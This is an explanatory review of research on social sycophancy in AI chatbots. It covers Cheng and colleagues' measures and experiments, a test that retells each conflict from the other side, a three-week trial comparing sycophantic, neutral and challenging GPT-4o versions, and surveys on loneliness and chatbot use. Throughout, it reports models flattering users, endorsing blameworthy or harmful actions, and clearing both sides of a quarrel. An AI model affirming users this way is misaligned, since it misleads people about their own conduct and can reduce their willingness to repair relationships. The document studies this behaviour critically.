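A chatbot can be socially sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it affirms the person while disagreeing with what they said. Cheng and colleagues focused on the most obvious form of social sycophancy, which is endorsing something the user has done or plans to do.

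They had GPT-4o sort replies into four groups. Some replies explicitly affirmed the action and some explicitly did not. Others affirmed it only by implication, for instance by helping without comment, and the rest were neutral or irrelevant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, describe how two students checked 800 of these labels. The students agreed with each other on only 49% of replies when they used all four groups, but on 84% when they considered only the two explicit ones. The main measure, called the action endorsement rate, therefore leaves out the other replies:

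action endorsement rate = explicitly affirming replies / (explicitly affirming replies + explicitly non-affirming replies).

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 people who have quarrelled with someone. It tells 24 of them that they acted well and 6 that they did not, and it offers suggestions to the other 70 without commenting on what they did. Its action endorsement rate is 24 / (24 + 6) = 80%, although it explicitly endorsed the user's behaviour in only 24% of its replies.

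The researchers tested 11 models on three kinds of material.

| Material | Number of items | Human rate | Average rate for the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions asking for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

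The human answers to the advice questions came from professional columnists and highly rated Reddit comments. The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose top comment blamed the author, so their selection explains the human rate of 0%. In one post, a visitor to a park without bins had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment explained that parks don't provide bins because they expect people to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the visitor and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

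For these posts, the models had to answer with a bare verdict. When the researchers let them reply freely, the average rate was 56%.

The harmful statements were single sentences from another Reddit forum. One writer was thinking of lying about having already sent some documents, and another was thinking of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models' results on these statements ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

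Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025. The commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which have since been replaced. Whether the newer models agree with users less may depend on the measure. Anthropic roughly halved Claude's sycophancy in difficult conversations about relationships from one version to another. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024. Every model it compared gave users more supporting considerations than opposing ones.

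### What "49% more often" means

In the *Science* paper's best-known result, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view. If the 49% were a relative increase, the models' rate on the advice questions would be 1.49 times the human rate of 39%, or about 58%.

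In the preprint, 577 of GPT-4o's 632 explicit replies to the advice questions affirmed the user's action (91.3%), compared with 369 of 943 human replies (39.1%). The average for all 11 models was 87.4%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and 2.2 times as high. The paper's "48%" for advice questions is therefore a difference in percentage points. The headline figure of 49% probably is too, since the three differences of 48, 51 and 47 points average 48.7.

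The ratio is larger than press reports suggested, but it covers a minority of replies. Readers can also use the preprint's counts to make a comparison that includes the replies the main measure leaves out.

| Reply to an advice question | Humans | GPT-4o | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed the action | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| Explicitly did not affirm it | 19% | 2% | 3% |
| Affirmed it by implication, or was neutral | 68% | 79% | 72% |

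Counted this way, the models affirmed users about twice as often as people did and withheld approval about a sixth as often. Much of the gap in the action endorsement rate therefore arises because chatbots rarely criticise. Two of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, explicitly affirmed users about as often as people did.

Only about 10% of all replies to the harmful statements explicitly affirmed the action. The 47% figure is based on the minority of replies that took a clear position.

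These figures fit the idea that a chatbot rarely says the user is wrong, but not that it nearly always says the user is right. How much this difference matters depends on how people read the large middle group of replies. If the woman who missed the promotion asks for help with an angry email to her manager and the chatbot simply writes it, she may reasonably take that as support. The students could not reliably distinguish such replies from neutral ones, so their number is unknown.

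GPT-4o also made occasional mistakes as a judge, so *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) added guidelines to the judge's instructions when it reused the same test.

### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

A model that clears someone whom Reddit users blamed might be flattering that person or applying different moral standards. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by taking 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the poster and having GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. A model that judges the conflict consistently should clear only one of the two people.

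In 48% of cases on average, the models told both people in the conflict that they were not in the wrong. In one conflict, a daughter refused to help her mother after her mother told her, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid." GPT-4o told each of them that she was not in the wrong, while Gemini blamed only the mother.

If a model agrees with whoever is talking, different morals cannot easily explain its answers. But the share of conflicts in which a model cleared both sides of blame varied far more between models than the rate on the advice questions did. Among the four commercial models, it was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. It was 68% for Llama-3-8B.

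Even these rates may include some reasonable answers. People who tell a story from their own side tend to leave things out, and GPT-4o may have done the same when it wrote as the person at fault. Someone who heard each account separately could honestly sympathise with both.

Measures of social sycophancy can also count politeness as agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took human comments that blamed a Reddit poster and reworded them to engage more with the poster's point of view, while keeping the verdict. The reworded comments scored as more sycophantic on common measures. A reply such as "I can see why you were hurt, but you still owe her an apology" could therefore count as sycophantic. This criticism applies most to measures that count emotional validation, and less to a test based only on the verdict.

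### Three experiments on users' judgment

Cheng and colleagues then tested how affirming replies affect the people who receive them, in three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house had told his family that his wife was pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, cried for the rest of the day when she found out. Reddit users had judged that the man was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said he wasn't. Participants read either GPT-4o's affirming reply or a reply in a similar style that gave the Reddit users' judgment. In each group, half the replies had a plain tone and half sounded like a close friend.

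The second experiment used the plain replies with 801 new participants. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though AI had generated every reply.

The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked people whether they had been in a situation "very similar" to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The 800 participants who qualified described their own conflict to a chatbot and exchanged eight messages with it. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the actions of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and those of the other half as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the participant asked about it.

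Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how the affirmed group's ratings differed from the disapproved group's, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage of the disapproved group's average.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
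|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two tones | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

After eight messages in the live chat, people who talked to the disapproving version rated their sense of being in the right at about 4.2, close to the midpoint of the scale, compared with about 5.2 for those who talked to the affirming version. The published confidence intervals imply a larger effect on feeling in the right (about d = 0.6) than on willingness to repair (just under d = 0.3).

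The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because participants knew only what they had just read about the situation. Someone who has had a real argument also remembers the other person's face and may already have apologised.

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person in the story. In these messages, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the recipient was fictional. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so many probably repeated the verdict they had just read.

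In an exploratory analysis of the live chats, the affirming version mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than 10% of its messages encouraged the participant to consider that person's point of view. This may be one reason for its effects. A friend who agreed that the partner had overreacted might still ask how the partner saw the evening.

Neither a friendlier tone nor an AI label changed the effect on people's judgment, and a stronger label does not seem to help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,800 people had similar eight-turn chats with an affirming chatbot. Above the chat, participants saw no label, a reminder that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described its harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not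 reduce its influence on them. Fogg and Nass found something similar in 1997, when people enjoyed compliments they knew were meaningless.

### How much people preferred the affirming replies

Participants rated affirming replies as 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, their average rating of how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions was 13% higher, at roughly 5.3 out of 7 instead of 4.7. This implies an effect size of about 0.3.

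This effect is fairly small given how different the two chatbots were. After eight messages with a chatbot whose replies treated their behaviour as unjustified, people still leaned towards using it again. Affirmation increased the chatbot's appeal, but most of that appeal must have come from something else, such as quick, polite replies about their problem.

For the experiment on tone, the preprint gives estimates of how far ratings of affirming replies exceeded ratings of disapproving ones in each style.

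| Rating | Advantage of affirmation, plain tone | Advantage of affirmation, friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Trust in its morality | 0.61 | −0.02 |

People liked disapproving replies almost as much as affirming ones when the replies sounded like a friend's. The friendly version of the disapproving reply about the pregnancy opened with a line about the importance of being honest, as a friend would be, and ended with reassurance. People who seem to want agreement may partly want to feel on good terms with the adviser.

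The evidence for this is tentative. Only the difference in moral trust was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. In the live chat, both versions were polite and empathetic, and people still preferred the affirming one. People may find kindly worded criticism easier to accept when it is about a character in a story than when it is about their own behaviour.

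Participants also preferred advice they thought came from a human. In the second experiment, labeling the advice as human raised willingness to return by 0.67 points, while affirmation raised it by 0.96. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that people value the same words more when they believe a person wrote them.

Many people did not notice that the chatbot was taking their side. In written reflections after the live chat, 7% of those in the affirming group spontaneously called the chatbot objective or unbiased, compared with 8% in the disapproving group. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, suggests this is because chatbots rarely tell users outright that they are right. One user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a real wish to understand the relationship.

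### Affirmation compared with disapproval

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply or a group that received no advice, so it is unclear how much of the one-point difference between 4.2 and 5.2 came from affirmation. If people would have rated themselves at 4.7 without advice, affirmation raised their confidence by half a point and disapproval lowered it by the same amount. If they would have rated themselves at 5.1, nearly the whole difference came from the disapproving chatbot. Participants did not rate themselves before the chat, so the data cannot distinguish these cases.

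The same problem affects the ratings of the chatbots, which may reflect a liking for affirmation or a dislike of blame. In the live chat, the blame was often undeserved, because Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, and the disapproving chatbot had to find the participant in the wrong whatever they told it. Preferring undeserved support to undeserved criticism is less surprising than preferring flattery to fair advice. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of whether people prefer flattery to fair advice, since the disapproving replies matched the verdict of Reddit users and people still rated the affirming replies more highly.

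Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as mildly affirming. That is a good reason to expect problems with a neutral condition, but measuring how much its effects differed from those of open agreement would still have been useful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) later compared an affirming chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides.

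### Strangers and friends as the standard

The benchmark for the chatbots was what strangers wrote, mostly on Reddit. Voters on r/AmITheAsshole reward blunt verdicts and have no relationship with the poster to protect. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used judgments from paid online workers, who were also strangers.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that affirming replies had changed participants' intentions but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng objected that highly rated comments may not reflect real social interactions and that people are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

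Cheng and colleagues responded that the right standard depends on the role a chatbot plays. Someone may use the same program as an editor, an assistant and a neutral adviser, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. They compared chatbots with uninvolved strangers because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. They left open whether chatbots agree with users more than close friends do.

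Friends are a more relevant comparison than Reddit users for explaining why people confide in chatbots. The woman who missed the promotion is probably choosing between ChatGPT and someone she knows. If her friends would take her side as often as ChatGPT does, its agreement gives her no reason to prefer it. Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees described friends and family who supported them this way. For someone whose family is critical, or who has no close friends, the difference could be as large as the one Cheng and colleagues measured, or larger.

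Friends may also affirm differently. *ELEPHANT* points out that a friend who gives advice about a relationship may have to live with the consequences for everyone involved. The woman's friend can agree tonight that the decision was unfair and next week advise her to congratulate her colleague. The friend may also know the colleague, which makes it harder to accept a one-sided account.

Meng also warned that less sycophantic chatbots could seem less empathetic and less useful, and argued that developers need to combine support with constructive disagreement. The ratings of friendly replies suggest that this may be possible, at least when someone reads a single message.

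### Intentions and actual decisions

All the participants were in the United States and fluent in English, so the results may not apply where people have different expectations of how directly an adviser should criticize them. The researchers also kept the conflicts in the live chat fairly minor to avoid distressing people or influencing serious decisions. An affirming reply might have less effect on someone who has thought about a family rift for years, or more effect on someone in the middle of a furious argument.

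Participants rated their intentions immediately after reading a reply or talking to a chatbot. The researchers did not contact them later to find out whether they had repaired their relationships or used a chatbot again. Someone can finish a chat convinced that she was right and still apologise the next morning because she wants to keep the friendship.

Evidence about decisions is less alarming. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared ordinary chatbots with versions made more sycophantic than any standard model it tested. The more sycophantic versions did not polarise people's choices. Making a choice in an experiment is different from apologising to a partner, but this result is a reason to be cautious about using a half-point drop in willingness to repair to predict what people will do.

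## A three-week trial of affirming advice

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming advice only with disapproving advice, and measured its effects right after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng, also tested a chatbot that takes no side. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. In the longest, people talked to the same chatbot twelve times over three weeks.

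### Three versions of GPT-4o

All the chatbots ran on the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. They differed in how they treated the user's views:

- The sycophantic version had a system prompt that told it to agree with the user and support their views.
- The researchers designed the neutral version to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Language models lean towards agreement even without instructions, so this took two steps. The model first drafted a reply, and a second pass then removed any validating or affirming language.
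- The challenging version had the neutral version's system prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

The neutral version is nearly ideal for testing whether affirmation is what draws the woman who missed the promotion, because it is as quick and private as ChatGPT but never takes her side. However, removing validating language probably removes some sympathy too, such as "it makes sense that you're upset", which a chatbot can say without endorsing anyone's view of a manager. Some of the sycophantic version's advantage may therefore come from sympathy rather than agreement.

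### What people want from friends and what the chatbot supplied

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, and the others did the same for an AI chatbot. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave them.

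| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from a close person than from AI (d) | How much more the sycophantic version gave than the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04, not significant | 0.07, not significant |

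Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI delivers the kinds of support people associate with close relationships. It delivers more of this support than a neutral chatbot, but nobody in the second study talked to a friend, so the results do not show that the chatbot gave as much comfort as a friend would have. We also cannot subtract one column from the other, because one measures the importance of support and the other measures the amount received.

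The last row helps separate affirmation from convenience. People felt they got about as much practical help from a chatbot that took no side as from one that agreed with them. Agreement mostly added comfort and recognition, along with some confidence about what to do next.

In the third study, 592 participants each named a person they would normally go to for advice about their situation, then talked to the chatbot. Afterwards they estimated how much effort it would take to make that person understand. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected more effort (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.27). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55% of the time.

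Feeling that one has talked enough could be good or bad. The woman may not need to call her friend if she has calmed down and knows what to do. But if she has only heard that her manager was unfair, she may skip the only conversation in which someone would have asked how her interview went. The study measured expectations, so it cannot show whether fewer people called a friend afterward.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

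For the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 people. They randomly assigned each person to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the three chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each with at least seven turns. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

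Participants picked their topics from a list of 16. The researchers chose topics involving possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement about these could do real harm. The trial is therefore better evidence about people who bring a dilemma to a chatbot than about people who chat with one for company. About 84% of those in the chatbot groups completed all twelve conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbot versions.

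The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Primary outcomes are the ones the researchers named in advance as their main tests.

| Outcome | Status | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between inclination to seek advice from close people and from the chatbot | Primary | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.33) |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | No significant difference |
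| Intellectual humility | Primary | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Primary | No significant difference (d = 0.09) |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | Primary | No significant difference (d = 0.14, p = 0.08) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Exploratory | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.26) |
| Time spent with other people | Not primary | No significant difference (d = −0.05) |

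By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to their chatbot as to friends and family. The shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. Statistically, feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling better after them for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Greater certainty about one's own views did not help explain the shift.

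That last result fits the ratings people gave after each conversation. The sycophantic group felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but more certain than the group that talked to the challenging version. The sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. They may well follow through. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's personal advice after a 20-minute conversation.

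Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks. It also rose in the neutral group, though it started lower there and climbed more slowly, so a chatbot doesn't need to agree with people for them to feel increasingly understood by it. The rise is odd because the program kept no memory of users between conversations. Perhaps people learned how to explain themselves to it, or grew used to it.

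The effect on feeling understood by other people is uncertain. The paper reports d = −0.18 with p = 0.295, but if the four groups were about the same size, a difference that large would normally be significant. One of the two figures may be a misprint. If the effect size is correct and the p-value is wrong, people in the sycophantic group felt somewhat less understood by other people.

The project also helps show whether affirmation makes people more self-righteous or disapproval makes them less so, which Cheng and colleagues could not determine. Compared with a neutral chatbot, an affirming one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, meaning people's willingness to accept that they could be wrong. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants who discussed a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's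 perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, and affirmation could still affect those.

### Why people were less satisfied with their social lives

The difference in satisfaction was 0.19 points out of 7, the same as if about one person in five had rated their social interactions a point lower and nobody else had changed. Both groups were still well above the midpoint of the scale. The published effect size of 0.26 is probably somewhat larger than the usual calculation would give, because for weekly measures the researchers divided the difference by the spread of people's averages across the weeks, which is generally smaller than the spread of individual answers.

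The figures also don't show that anyone became less satisfied than they would have been without AI, because satisfaction was measured weekly and the group with no chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and end. The neutral version might instead have made people happier with their friends, for instance by suggesting how a friend saw things. The researchers did find that the sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

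Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest that people compare the chatbot with other people. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social interactions, and the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. How understood people felt by the chatbot did not account for the effect on its own. If this is right, the woman's friend listens as well as before but seems less special because the woman now feels almost as understood when she talks to ChatGPT.

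However, the friends' lead over the chatbot also depends on how participants rate their friends. Suppose two participants both rate the chatbot 5 for understanding them, but one rates her friends 6 and the other rates his 5. His friends have the smaller lead, and he is probably less happy with his social life, although he rates the chatbot no higher than she does. The lead could therefore be linked to satisfaction even if nobody compares friends with chatbots.

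The comparison explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. A stricter test would compare people who feel equally understood by their friends, to see whether those who feel more understood by a chatbot are less satisfied. That link would still be a correlation, because the researchers randomised only the chatbot's style. After they accounted for how much more understood people felt by the chatbot than by their friends, the remaining effect on satisfaction was no longer significant (p = 0.13), but it was still more than half of the total.

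The three-week trial found no effect on time with others, while in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time socialising. The difference may be due to what each study compared. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with largely doing without it, whereas both groups in the three-week trial had the same number of conversations with a chatbot. The trial therefore couldn't show whether using a chatbot reduces time with friends, but it does suggest that an agreeable chatbot reduces it no more than a neutral one.

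### Choosing among the three versions

The fifth study comes closest to testing whether affirmation attracts people. Each of 500 participants described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation with each of the three versions, which appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

The sycophantic version came first with 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

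People who picked the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often praised its objectivity. Some of the young adults Wan and Hwang interviewed similarly wanted an outsider to tell them if they were wrong.

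Affirmation attracts people even when a less affirming chatbot offers the same speed and privacy, though about 45% turned it down after trying it. Three turns is very short, and users who enjoy being told they are right may find it hollow within days, as some GPT-4o users apparently did in April 2025. The three-week trial showed little sign of this, since ratings of the conversations stayed flat or declined only slightly.

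More affirmation does not always make a chatbot more appealing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used chatbots for everyday tasks. They were less satisfied with an "objective" version than with an ordinary one or either of two deliberately sycophantic ones. The ordinary version had the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust, though its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. People also didn't talk longer with a flattering chatbot, averaging 3.28 exchanges with the most sycophantic version and 3.57 with the objective one.

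*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) graded replies from critical to extremely flattering and asked people how warm they seemed. In most situations, people found neutral or moderately affirming replies warmest and sycophantic ones less warm. But in conflicts in personal relationships, warmth ratings rose again for the most flattering replies, so people may be less likely to notice or mind excessive flattery when they are upset about someone close to them.

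Because most people picked the sycophantic version, Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering users a choice of styles will do much to limit sycophancy. They suggest testing whether warnings change which version people choose. The labels in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* did not reduce an affirming chatbot's influence, but this result doesn't show whether labels would lead people to choose a different chatbot.

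### The argument that relationships need effort

Affirming chatbots may make friends seem like hard work, but the social psychologist Anat Perry describes social friction as feedback. Perry, who also worked on the experiments about waiting for a human reply, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026) to accompany Cheng and colleagues' paper in *Science*. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry told Scientific American. A friend who winces at the story of a quarrel shows the speaker how other people will take it. Someone who hears only agreement misses this feedback and, Perry argues, gets worse at dealing with people.

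In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) compare loneliness to hunger or pain, an unpleasant signal that makes people do something they need to do. A lonely person accepts an invitation they would usually decline or writes to a friend they haven't seen for months. If a chatbot relieves the loneliness without providing friends, the person loses the motivation to seek company.

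They also argue that effort makes things meaningful until it becomes overwhelming, but most of their evidence for this is about work. In one line of research, people asked as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text by AI. The analogy between writing and friendship may be a good one, but a demanding friend can also exhaust people and give them nothing back.

Hartford and Stein (2024), in *The Machine Speaks*, argue that effort between people can both reveal care and create it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long illness shows her how much he loves her, and he may come to love her more by doing it. By contrast, once Facebook began reminding people of birthdays, a birthday greeting no longer showed that the sender had remembered.

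An hour on the phone therefore offers the woman who missed the promotion something ChatGPT cannot, even if the chatbot's sentences are better, because she and her friend both know that the friend gave up an hour for her. This would help explain why Wenger and colleagues' participants kept choosing human replies although they rated the AI ones higher. Hartford and Stein's own worry, though, is about people letting AI write their messages to each other. They find the arguments for therapeutic chatbots compelling and leave open how valuable it is to talk to a machine.

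Each evening the woman spends with ChatGPT, her friend also loses a chance to be kind to her. In *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, Shastry, Fernandes and Gray argue that people will stop asking each other for empathy, because asking often imposes on the other person and often brings unwelcome advice. They argue that people will then stop giving it too.

### The reply from defenders of empathic AI

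Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) start *In praise of empathic AI* with the faults of human empathy. People get tired of listening, avoid making the effort with strangers and feel more for members of their own group. A chatbot expresses sympathy for the tenth complaint as readily as for the first. Inzlicht (2024) later explained in *The Anti-Anti Approach* that the article was meant less to celebrate AI than to answer a line of criticism that Perry first set out.

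The defence is strongest when a person has nobody else to turn to. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a gap between the empathy people need and the empathy others supply. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives a text at 2 a.m. as an example of what Desmond Ong and colleagues call the "AI advantage", but says only people can offer physical presence and shared vulnerability. Without a chatbot, a person whose friends are asleep, worn out or unsympathetic gets no support, rather than valuable friction. The friction argument also depends on friends pushing back, but many of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had gone to a chatbot because their friends never did.

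Bloom and Inzlicht helped write both *In praise of empathic AI* and *Against frictionless AI*, which are more compatible than their titles suggest. Zohar and colleagues, who wrote the second, think it would be cruel to deny a chatbot to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. They worry more about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships and have more to lose by skipping the difficult parts. Inzlicht and colleagues had already warned in the first paper that people who get used to tireless empathy may judge the more limited human kind more harshly, which could deepen the loneliness they hoped AI would relieve.

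### How far the trial supports either side

That warning is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found two years later. People who had just received affirmation expected a conversation with a friend to take more effort, and over three weeks of affirming chats they were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. The result is somewhat stronger evidence because the defenders of empathic AI had predicted it themselves. But the support is still modest, since the difference in satisfaction was small and came from an exploratory measure, and only one of the four primary outcomes changed significantly.

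The evidence that affirming advice leads to social withdrawal is weaker. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says AI can help people who use it deliberately alongside other support, for example by relieving social anxiety. But it also warns that receiving affirmation without having to give anything in return can make relationships feel less satisfying and contribute to long-term withdrawal. The trial found lower satisfaction with relationships but no sign of withdrawal. Perry's claim about learning remains largely untested, because unchanged humility after three weeks doesn't show how well someone handles a quarrel.

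Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Small effects do add up across that many people, but an average of 0.19 points could be a barely noticeable change for everyone or a serious one for a few, and it doesn't show whether the effect grows. The preference for the chatbot shifted early and then held steady, which looks more like a one-time change than a gradual one, but the feeling of being understood was still rising at the end. Commercial chatbots can also remember their users, and the researchers expect memory to make people feel understood even without agreement. On the other hand, most users would probably get less agreement from an ordinary chatbot than participants got from the sycophantic version.

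The small numbers give the defenders little support either. Affirmation made people feel better after each conversation, but it didn't make them humbler or help them feel more understood by the people around them. Researchers have linked both benefits to feeling understood by another person. The trial also mainly compared two chatbots, so it is poor evidence on whether someone with nobody to call is better off with a chatbot than without one, which is the question the defenders care about most.

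## Whether affirmation appeals more to vulnerable people

Vulnerable people may get more affirmation from chatbots without finding it more appealing than other people do. Lonely or anxious people may use chatbots more for other reasons, such as convenience or fear of rejection, and chatbots may agree more readily with someone who sounds upset. The woman who missed the promotion might open ChatGPT more often during a lonely month, and get more agreement because her messages sound sad, without liking agreement any more than before.

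### Whether vulnerable people use chatbots more

Surveys usually find that people who are lonelier or more socially anxious rely on chatbots more, but the strength of the link varies widely. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) surveyed adults in China who had used a chatbot in the previous six months. *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed undergraduates at one university in western China. *Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who already used Chinese companion apps.

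The table gives correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically.

| Survey | People | Measure of chatbot use | Correlation with social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 395 | Reliance on chatbots for information, emotional support and decisions | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues | 400 | Problematic use | 0.28 |
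| Sun and colleagues | 712 | Intention to keep using companion apps, use them more and recommend them | 0.31 |

Social anxiety accounts for about 39% of the variation in the first survey but only 8% to 10% in the others. The first survey is also the least specific to companionship, since an anxious person who asks ChatGPT to check every email could score high on reliance without confiding in it.

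Shen and colleagues also asked people how much support they felt they had from family and friends. Their figures imply that, on seven-point scales, each extra point of social anxiety went with about 0.56 extra points of reliance among people with little support and about 0.42 among people with a lot. The link was only slightly weaker with more support, and accounting for this difference explained just 0.7% more of the variation in reliance.

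Among the students, loneliness had a correlation of 0.41 with problematic use and predicted it better than social anxiety did. Once Li and colleagues accounted for loneliness and self-control, social anxiety was no longer a significant predictor. This fits a lack of company better than a fear of being judged as an explanation, though the two often occur in the same people.

Sun and colleagues found that social anxiety did not significantly predict the intention to use companion apps after they adjusted for how useful, easy, enjoyable, trustworthy and human-like people found them (β = 0.069, p = 0.062). This seems to be stronger evidence against a role for social anxiety, but socially anxious people also tended to find the apps more useful (r = 0.44). If that is why they want to keep using them, adjusting for usefulness removes part of social anxiety's effect. The questions about social anxiety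 also mostly concerned shyness with strangers, and someone who is shy with strangers may have close friends.

That survey also cannot show who is likely to start using companion apps, because everyone in it already used them. A comparison between users and other people would be more informative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of student users of an AI companion were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations. If the groups were comparable, lonely students would be about eight times as likely as other students to use the companion, since the odds of being lonely were 9 to 1 among users and about 1.1 to 1 among students in general. Differences in how researchers recruited the two groups could explain some of this gap.

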